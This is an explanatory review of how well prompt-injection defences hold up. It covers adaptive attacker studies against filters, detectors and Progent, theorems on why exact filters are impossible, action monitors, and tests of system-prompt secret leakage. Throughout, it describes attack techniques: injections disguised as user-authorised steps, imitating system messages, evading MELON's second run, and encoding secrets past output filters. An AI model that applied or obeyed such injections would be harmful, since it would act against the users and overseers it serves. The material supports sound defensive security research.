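As of June 2026, nobody had independently run the same test on CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar systems using attackers who knew how they worked. Narisetty and colleagues warned that month that researchers had tested these systems only against static attacks. Static tests had also made twelve earlier defences look strong before attackers adapted to them. Progent is a partial exception, because its developers had tried adaptive attacks on the model that updates its policies. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that those attacks succeeded only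 about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces and ran the whole test three times. For the adaptive attack, they hand-wrote an injection that presented the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, hoping to persuade the model that writes Progent's policies to permit the action. The table shows the average attack success rates.

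| Workplace | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. That may be partly because the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the order sound harmless to the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow it. The workspace results are not evidence for or against Progent, because the undefended agent already ignored every injection there.

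The test covered only one defence, one small model and one style of attack, which was written by hand and not optimised by computer. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, also wrote the policies, whereas GPT-4o wrote them in Progent's original evaluation. The researchers did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only actions the policy already permitted. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, but they describe the result as preliminary and say it does not prove such defences are harder to beat.

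Ma and colleagues provide broader evidence from attacks that a language model revised over six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the revised attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, no more often than the standard attack. Revision raised the success rate from zero to 28.0% against the detector PIGuard, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which restricts tool calls but uses a language model to judge suspicious instructions while the agent is working. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary work the most on four of the five models. The attacker in these tests could see only whether an attempt succeeded and did not know which defence was in place. An attacker who knew the policy could look for a harmful action that it permits.

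## Can a fixed set of patterns, or any filter, be complete?

The difficulty in filtering is stopping every injection without ever interrupting honest work. A filter that blocks every input does only the first, and one that blocks nothing does only the second. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a filter sound if it blocks everything it should, permissive if it passes everything it should, and exact if it does both. There are several arguments that an exact filter is impossible, but they rest on different assumptions. Some apply only to lists of phrases, while others apply to any program that classifies text.

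### Rewording a sentence

The harmless sentence "Please send the quarterly report to Maria today" has eight words. If a writer has five suitable choices for each word, the sentence has 5⁸ = 390,625 versions. A ninth word with five choices would bring the total to almost two million. These counts exclude versions that change the word order or translate the sentence.

A single regular expression can match all 390,625 versions by listing five alternatives for each of the eight positions, or 40 words in total. It misses any version that uses an unlisted word. If an attacker thinks of a sixth word for each position, there are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 versions, and the expression matches only 23% of them. The filter's author can add the missing words after seeing them in an attack, but the attacker can then look for others.

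David C warns against deny-lists because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack", and advises buyers to beware of any product that supposedly "stops" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

Computer viruses raised the same problem four decades ago. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, observed that no detection scheme catches every virus, even though a scheme can be designed to catch any particular one. In one example, a scanner that looks for the identifying number on a virus's first line fails if whoever wrote the virus changes the number.

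A finite deny-list therefore can't catch every reworded attack unless its patterns are so broad that they also block a lot of honest text. An allow-list doesn't have this weakness. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that a system can exclude everything unexpected by accepting only inputs from an approved set, though this makes the model less useful. The rewording argument also doesn't settle whether trained detectors can be complete, since they can recognise wording that nobody listed.

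### The same words as a request and as an attack

An assistant should comply with the sentence "Forward the March invoices to Dana" if the user typed it, but the same sentence is an injection if it appears in a stranger's email that the user only wanted summarised.

Suppose a filter sees only the text and must either block it or pass it. If the same sentence could be a user's request or an injection, a filter that always gives the same output for the same text will get one of the two cases wrong. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a filter that blocks the sentence with probability *p* wrongly blocks the user's request with probability *p* and wrongly passes the injection with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates always add up to 1, however much training or computing power the filter has.

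The argument applies to pattern filters, detectors and language model judges, but only if they receive the text alone. A developer can also supply the source, for example by screening tool results and leaving the user's own messages unscreened. This solves the problem in the invoice example, but a similar one remains. One user may ask for a summary of an email, while another asks the assistant to do whatever the same email requests. The text and its source are the same in both cases, and only the user's task differs.

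*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences and concluded that 34 could not support tasks in which the agent's actions should depend on what it finds. For example, a user may tell a coding agent to follow the commands in a project's README file.

The surrounding text can matter too, since a security article may quote an injection in order to explain it. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector that uses both the surroundings and the user's request. It relies on an encoder φ, a model that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each sentence *s*ⱼ in a document *s* retrieved for the request *q*, the software calculates two lists:

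φ(*s*ⱼ) and φ(*q*, *s*) − φ(*q*, *s* without *s*ⱼ)

The first list represents the sentence alone. The second measures how much the sentence changes the combined meaning of the request and document. A small classifier uses both to decide whether to remove the sentence.

Liu and colleagues then withheld parts of this information to see how much each part contributed. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn under a static attack.

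| Information the detector received | Ordinary tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Sentence, surrounding text and user's request | 36.7% | 3.5% |
| Sentence and surrounding text | 28.3% | 7.9% |
| Sentence and user's request | 16.7% | 2.8% |

When the detector was not given the user's request, it missed more attacks and disrupted more legitimate work. Without the surrounding text, it stopped slightly more attacks, but only because it removed so much content that the agent could do few of its ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo's simpler tasks, the three versions differed by at most 6.6 percentage points on any measure, so the benefit of context depends on the task. The detector removes whole sentences, so when an attacker puts an instruction inside a useful sentence, the agent loses the useful part too.

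Detectors that look for harmful content have a related weakness. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that they scored a harmless-sounding injected request close to zero.

Even with the text, its source and the user's task, a filter may not be able to identify an attack. Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel a booking if the forecast is for rain, and an attacker posts a false forecast. A true forecast could contain the same words on the same website. Wang and colleagues tested several defences against such false facts. MELON and Progent stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent use an unauthorised tool, but they did not perform significantly better than an undefended agent when the attacker fabricated the facts behind a decision.

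### Policies that no algorithm can decide

A filter may have all the relevant information and still have no reliable way to work out the answer. Computer scientists call a question decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the correct answer. Some precisely worded questions are undecidable.

Cohen proved this for virus detection, where a virus is a program that infects other programs. Suppose a perfect virus detector existed. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, it infects nothing, and if the detector classifies it as harmless, it spreads. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

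Evans reaches the same conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* from the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer it for every program. Evans takes any program, makes it write to temporary files that the computer later discards so that it can't infect anything, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program is a virus if and only if the original program stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

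Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Glukhov and colleagues applied the theorem to language models in 2023. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on certain words, from semantic rules about what a text means or does. When texts can describe programs and a rule concerns how those programs behave, no filter on the model's inputs or outputs can apply the rule correctly to every text.

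Amer and colleagues proved a more general theorem in November 2026. Let Σ* be the set of all finite strings of characters, and let the policy *B* be the set of outputs that the developer wants to forbid. A guard is an algorithm *F*(*u*, *w*) that takes a prompt *u* and an output *w*, and returns 1 to block the output or 0 to pass it. For a model that can produce every string in Σ*, their Theorem 1 is:

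an exact guard exists ⇔ *B* is decidable

If *B* is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. A sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

An algorithm that decides *B* can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists, and take any string *w*. A program can try every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces *w*. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. The program then gives the guard that prompt and *w*, and the guard's output determines whether *w* is in *B*. The search and the guard together therefore decide *B*.

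If *B* is undecidable, a guard must make infinitely many mistakes. If it were wrong about only finitely many strings, say 50, a program could store those strings in a table and reverse the guard's answer for each. The corrected program would decide *B*, which is impossible.

Whether a perfect guard exists thus depends on what the policy forbids:

| Forbidden outputs | Can an algorithm always decide? | Reason |
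|---|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase on a fixed list | Yes | Software can scan the text once from start to finish |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within 1,000 steps | Yes | Software can run the program for 1,000 steps |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No | A program may run for any length of time before acting |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | This follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |

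A pattern filter can enforce a list of banned phrases without error and still miss attacks, because the list is only a substitute for what the developer wants to prevent. An attacker can make the same request in words that aren't on the list.

### From outputs to injected inputs

Theorem 1 is about a model's outputs, but part of the reasoning also applies to injections, which are inputs. An attacker can write any string, so an exact filter would have to classify every possible input correctly. Such a filter would be an algorithm for deciding which inputs are injections, so if that question is undecidable, no exact input filter exists.

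It is hard to prove that detecting prompt injection is undecidable for a real agent. Amer and colleagues come closest. They prove that no algorithm can identify all messages that lead their recipient to take a harmful action, if the recipient carries out any program described in a message exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They caution that an agent does not meet this condition just because it reads documents and is susceptible to prompt injection. Real agents make mistakes, ignore some instructions and run out of memory.

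A real context window is also finite, so it can hold only a finite number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A table giving the right answer for each would be an exact filter, provided that the text and any other information in the table determined the answer. Nobody could build such a table, but because it exists in principle, undecidability doesn't apply. Amer and colleagues make the same point about outputs of limited length. An exact guard exists for each limit, although for an undecidable policy no single method can construct the guard for every limit.

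Evans likewise warns against overstating the theorem about viruses. Every real computer has finite memory, so in theory the halting problem can be solved for it by running a program until it halts or the computer must have repeated an earlier state, though this would take an astronomically large number of steps. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but they cite malware detection as evidence that judging what a program does remains difficult in practice.

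Their second theorem does hold for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user requests, and that the filter has no information about which code the user can read. Any harmless-looking output could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a consistent filter must permit all outputs or none. The theorem covers only outputs, and Glukhov and colleagues state that they have no equivalent for inputs.

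### Filters that run faster than the model

If an exact filter for a finite context window exists only as an impossibly large table, a practical filter has to approximate it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no practical filter can do nearly as well as the exact one.

The theorem concerns a filter that checks prompts before they reach a model. The filter's developers can experiment with the model, but the filter itself has no access to the model's internal workings and must run much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make it produce harmful outputs, and no such filter can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The proof depends on a cryptographic assumption that certain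 problems cannot be solved quickly.

"Cannot distinguish" has a precise meaning here. For any filter *F* that is fast enough,

Pr[*F* blocks an adversarial prompt] − Pr[*F* blocks an innocent prompt] ≈ 0

A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts would therefore catch only about 1% of the adversarial ones. To catch nearly all the attacks, it would have to block nearly all the innocent prompts too. This conclusion is much stronger than Theorem 1, which allows a guard to make infinitely many mistakes and still be right almost all the time.

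However, the theorem shows only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They argue that the result is still relevant because theoretical weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed artificial. Such precedents are a reason not to assume real models are immune, but they aren't evidence that any particular model has the weakness.

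The theorem also covers only filters that run faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this limit realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would raise the questions of why anyone needed the original model and how to make the filter itself safe. But some defences against prompt injection, such as MELON and AttriGuard, do use that much computing power. They run the agent a second time and compare its actions, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Ball and colleagues have two further theorems that cover much slower filters, but these assume that the model actively cooperates with the malicious users. In an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker deceives the model.

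Ball and colleagues conclude from their results that external filters cannot make a model safe. Their theorems rule out any method of building efficient filters that would work for every possible model, but they leave open whether a good filter exists for a particular model.

### Defences that rewrite the prompt

Some defences rewrite suspicious text instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on one class of these, with a proof that they also checked by computer. They represent the defence as a function *D* that turns each prompt *x* into another prompt *D*(*x*), and use a score *f*(*x*) for how unsafe the model's response to *x* would be. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The developer might want three things from *D*:

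- Continuity: similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt, so honest text passes through unchanged.
- Completeness: *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt, so the model's response is always safe.

If the set of prompts is connected, meaning that it has no gaps, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, no defence can have all three properties. As a safe prompt gradually changes into an unsafe one, its score changes continuously, so there is a first prompt *z* with a score of exactly τ. The prompts just before *z* are safe, so the defence leaves them unchanged. Because similar prompts must have similar rewrites, it must leave *z* unchanged too. The score after the defence is therefore still τ, which is not below the threshold.

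The prompt that the theorem guarantees will get through is exactly on the threshold, and Bhatt and colleagues note that this is harmless if the model responds to it with something like a polite refusal. Their proof that clearly unsafe prompts also get through needs further assumptions, including that the score rises steeply enough near the threshold. In their data, GPT-5-Mini never scored above the chosen threshold, so the theorem did not apply to it.

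More importantly, most filters don't work this way. Bhatt and colleagues say the theorem doesn't cover blocklists, yes-or-no classifiers, or systems that reject some inputs. A blocklist is not continuous, because changing one letter of a message can change whether the list blocks it. The theorem also doesn't cover checks on outputs, human review, or training the model itself.

Real text consists of separate tokens, so one prompt can't change smoothly into another. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a second version for a finite set of prompts. If a defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes every response safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. For an injection filter, this is often the intended result. If the recruiter's software deletes the hidden sentence from a CV, the scoring model receives the same text as if the candidate had never added it.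 The developer still needs to keep the original, because nobody can detect the attempt from the cleaned version.

### What an incomplete filter can still do

None of these theorems gives an error rate for ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that a guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings and still make mistakes rarely. Suppose that outputs occur with known probabilities, and choose any small error rate δ, such as one in a million. Some finite set of strings accounts for more than 1 − δ of all outputs. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in that set never passes a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks less than δ of all outputs. Such a guard exists even for an undecidable policy, although no general method can construct it.

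Attackers don't choose text according to ordinary probabilities, however, so a low average error rate may offer little protection against them. Let α be the probability that an attacker is behind a given use of the system, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss this would cause. If no use produces a negative loss, then

expected loss per use ≥ ασλ

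Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000. The expected loss is then at least 0.0001 × 0.5 × $10,000, or 50 cents per use, however rarely the guard makes mistakes on honest text. If a better filter cut the attacks' success rate from 50% to 5%, this minimum would fall to 5 cents. The filter would still be incomplete, but it would be worth having if it cost less than it saved.

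An attacker who can keep trying is harder to stop. If a filter blocks 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But on average the attacker would fail nine times before succeeding, and each failure leaves evidence. David C similarly recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Logging helps only if someone examines the logs and can respond in time.

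Cohen proved that perfect detection of viruses was impossible, and similarly concluded that defenders might accept both false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch a large number, although an attacker who knew the detection threshold could keep below it. Amer and colleagues recommend that any rule about the meaning or effect of text specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to, and the assumed attacker. This gives suppliers a requirement they can test a filter against, instead of an impossible requirement that it never make a mistake.

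### Stopping actions instead of text

A perfect guarantee is sometimes possible if the software checks what an agent does instead of what it reads. Amer and colleagues define a monitor as an algorithm that examines each action just before a program performs it and can stop the program. The policy, which they call Bad, is the set of forbidden sequences of actions. Once a sequence is forbidden, it remains forbidden whatever the program does next. Their Theorem 2 is the counterpart of the theorem about guards:

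an exact monitor exists ⇔ Bad is decidable

The same condition is much easier for a monitor to satisfy. No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever send an email outside the company, but a monitor doesn't have to predict this. It can wait until the program tries to send an email, compare the recipient's address with a list of permitted ones, and stop the program if the address isn't there. This prevents every forbidden email, however the attacker worded the injection, without stopping any program that follows the policy.

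This guarantee holds only if the developer can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe every action and stop each forbidden one before it takes effect. A monitor that checks emails but not web requests would miss data that leaves in a web address, the route used in EchoLeak.

The original difficulty returns if the policy depends on what a message means. Suppose the developer wants to forbid any email containing a program that would damage the recipient's computer. The monitor would have to judge the program before the email left, and Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can do this exactly if the policy is undecidable. A monitor on the recipient's computer could still stop the program when it attempted a forbidden action.

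A monitor can also enforce the wrong policy perfectly. If Dana's address is on the permitted list, the monitor will let the March invoices go to Dana whether the user or a stranger asked to send them, unless the policy also tracks sources, as in CaMeL and FIDES.

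## Do measured success rates hold against attackers who adapt?

No practical filter catches every injection, so a developer choosing a defence has to compare how often each one fails. Most published failure rates come from tests that use a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can rewrite a failed injection and try again, and may then succeed far more often than the published rate.

### Why static tests mislead

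A static test shows how a defence handles a fixed list of attacks, and a detector can do well on it by learning the wording those attacks share. In most uses of machine learning this would still help somewhat, because future inputs tend to resemble past ones, but an attacker can deliberately write something that doesn't. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence that stops almost every attack on a public benchmark can be among the first to fail against a new attack.

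A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. Ma and colleagues, who built the adaptive benchmark AutoDojo, found that AgentDojo's standard injection succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so any defence added to that model would look excellent. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the standard injection never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but an automated search for better injections succeeded in 75% of cases.

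Image recognition researchers met the same problem years earlier. They found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defences stopped the known attacks but failed against attacks adapted to them. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study that broke thirteen defences whose developers had already used adaptive tests. An adaptive test can therefore still be a poor one, because the result also depends on how hard the attacker tries.

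### Knowledge, feedback and the number of tries

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's writing on military ciphers in 1883. This assumption is realistic for published defences, since anyone can read the paper. Attackers differ in their access to the model. Some have its parameters and can calculate which changes to an injection would help most. Others can only send text and read the reply, sometimes with token probabilities.

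Attackers can improve faster when they get more detailed feedback. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded cannot tell which of fifty failures came closest. If the attacker can also see a detector's score, an injection that scores 0.91 is a better one to revise than one that scores 0.99, because it is closer to getting under a threshold of 0.90. An agent's visible reasoning and tool calls can provide similar clues.

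The number of tries matters even for an attacker who learns nothing. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

A defence with an attack success rate of 1% offers little protection against someone who can try 100 times. In indirect prompt injection, another try might be a second email to the same person, or another visitor's agent reading the same web page.

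Real attempts are rarely independent, however. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, the formula would give 99% after 24. Probably some cases were much easier to attack than others, and about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts. An average of 1% could likewise mean that an attack always works in one case out of 100 and never in the rest. Repeating the same attack would then gain nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

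### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen for each one. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, jailbreaks. Every attacker followed the same basic cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them and using the most promising ones to propose more.

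- The gradient-based attacker used the model's internal calculations to choose replacement tokens. The researchers consider this method unreliable for text and used it only on RPO.
- The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model that revised each attack over five rounds. Training then changed the attacker's own parameters to favour what had worked.
- The search attacker kept a pool of injections and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the promising ones, with up to 800 queries to the target for each case. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10.
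- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know whether a defence was present.

#### Marking and repetition

AgentDojo's static attack had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and the sandwich defence. The search attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The 1% overstates spotlighting's own effect, because it came from using spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting reduced the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

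Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's own. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against these injections, since the model already treats the attacker's task as part of that request. RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt, failed in 96% of cases against the gradient-based attacker and 98% against the attacker using reinforcement learning.

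#### Training

Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time in the static AgentDojo test and 96% of the time with the search attacker. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried, usually because the attacker imitated a system message. Circuit Breakers also failed every time.

Developers had trained these defences mainly on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that similar training failed for image classifiers, and that training gave meaningful protection only when the attacks were optimised during the process. OpenAI later trained against such attacks with IH-Challenge and GPT-Red, so the study's results don't show how well those methods work.

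#### Detectors and hidden tests

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attacker succeeded in at least 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. The attacker received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not have. The contest entrants received no such scores and still produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors.

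DataSentinel and MELON both rely on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. The reinforcement learning attacker got past DataSentinel by redefining the assigned task, and the model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attacker beat MELON in 76% of cases without knowing the defence's design. With MELON's paper and code, it found injections that took effect in the real run but not in MELON's second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

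#### Differences between models

The search results for two of the four models show how much depends on the model as well as the defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwich | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
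| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive test showed differences between the defences that the static test did not. Spotlighting, Model Armor and PIGuard each appeared to give the model some extra protection. Nasr and colleagues believe that attackers with a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, for instance by running several searches at once.

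Some defences also made attackers need more queries. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard on Gemini, and from 58 to 110 with MELON on GPT-5 Mini. An attacker can easily automate 110 queries on their own copy of a system, but sending 110 suspicious emails to one company might attract attention.

#### People against automated search

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each a particular combination of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of entrants could try separately and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

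People may have since lost this advantage, because OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better in 2026 than the human participants on scenarios from another competition.

Large contests show whether anyone can break a defence, but their average success rates are harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard on and 9.3% without it. A detector that only removes text is unlikely to make a model follow more injected instructions, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how hard they tried. Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced entrants, or people who submit the same text repeatedly, can account for most attempts.

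#### What the study leaves open

The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attack would take. The success rates they measured are therefore poor estimates of how often criminals would succeed. They also left out CaMeL and other designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a design could not have changed the plan, so the study does not provide evidence against privilege separation.

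### A cheaper attacker that others can repeat

Ma and colleagues object that the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study often needed a person's help, which makes them hard to reproduce. AutoDojo revises injections automatically, and only six times each. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads a ranked list of earlier injections, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new one.

The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so AutoDojo scores an injection by how many different user tasks it hijacks. This fits an attacker who places one text on a public page, can't tailor it to each visitor, and learns that it worked when, for example, a payment arrives.

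Even this limited attacker raised attack success rates against filters. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AutoDojo's revisions increased the rate from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%.

The measured success rate depended heavily on the quality of the attacker. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of queries, and the best of them succeeded against PIGuard 18.1% of the time. A developer who had tested with that attack would have reported a rate ten points too low, even though the test was adaptive.

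AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard also depended on the task. It was 17.3% when the user specified the whole action and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside content, because the attacker could then disguise the injection as ordinary data.

Several defences that restrict actions held up better. AutoDojo's revised attacks did not improve on the standard attack against Progent, as the section on limiting a deceived model described. CaMeL and ROPE check where the values in a tool call came from, so rewording an injection can't get past them if their policies are correct. None of these systems needs to recognise the injection, so the attacker has less to adapt to.

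### A fixed filter for a fixed secret

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied a narrower problem, in which a developer has put three secrets, such as an access token, in the system message. The attacker was a language model that sent messages directly to the target, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off. It wrote ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and used the target's replies to revise the best ones.

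The researchers gave each reply a leak score from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for other parts of the system message. The table shows when a reply first scored at least 0.9 against each defence.

| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter and model-based detector on the input | 39 |
| Written rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
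| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Written priority levels for system and user text | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of the above together | None in 500 rounds |

The priority levels were only labels in the prompt, so this did not test instruction-hierarchy training. The severe leaks came suddenly, after long periods with almost none. The worst score for the repeated security rules was 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277. Deep and colleagues conclude that a test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can badly overestimate a defence.

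The output filter, a separate program, blocked any reply containing text from the system message. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, three with the filter alone and three with every defence, so 15,000 seems to be the total for each setup.

This result doesn't rule out leaks, because the scoring program looked for exact matches, as the filter did. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the reply could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their test shows only that the filter reliably blocked the secrets in their original form.

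Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing and that the paper recommends. But their simplest advice, which doesn't depend on the filter, is for developers to keep passwords out of the context window and let ordinary software use them, so that the model has no password to reveal.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies now publish results for their own models, often in system cards, which describe how a model was tested before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. In a separate audit, the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An attacker might exploit that tendency despite the model's good benchmark score. Anthropic has since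 released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed their system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8.

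According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. About 1 in 10,000 direct attacks and 1 in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have resisted most public tests. The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with a research defence, says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to include successful attacks on that model. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, so a model that resists injection in short tasks may still fail in longer ones. However, the company has a commercial interest in showing that its attacks are strong.

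The clearest figures on added safeguards are for Anthropic's earlier 2026 models. The browser results in the table come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the company's data, and the graphical interface results come from VentureBeat's reporting.

| Model and setting | Attack success without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, browser | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Sonnet 4.6, browser | 55.41% | 4.05% |
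| Mythos Preview, browser | 0.68% | 0.00% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

In the browser, the newer Mythos Preview resisted attacks better without safeguards than either older model did with them. The safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 by 91% in the browser, but by only 27% after 200 attempts through a graphical interface. Even without safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Its attack success rate therefore depends on what the agent is doing and how long the attacker persists.

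### Why the figures are not comparable

Published rates often use different units. Opus 5's 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark is the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Sol's figure implies a 2.87% failure rate on OpenAI's own set of attacks. These similar rates therefore don't show that the models are about equally resistant.

Results from one company can be just as hard to compare. Anthropic reported an 8.0% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension without added safeguards, and 80.41% for Opus 4.6 in a browser. The increase more plausibly reflects a stronger attacker or a different way of counting, since the newer model is unlikely to have been ten times easier to attack.

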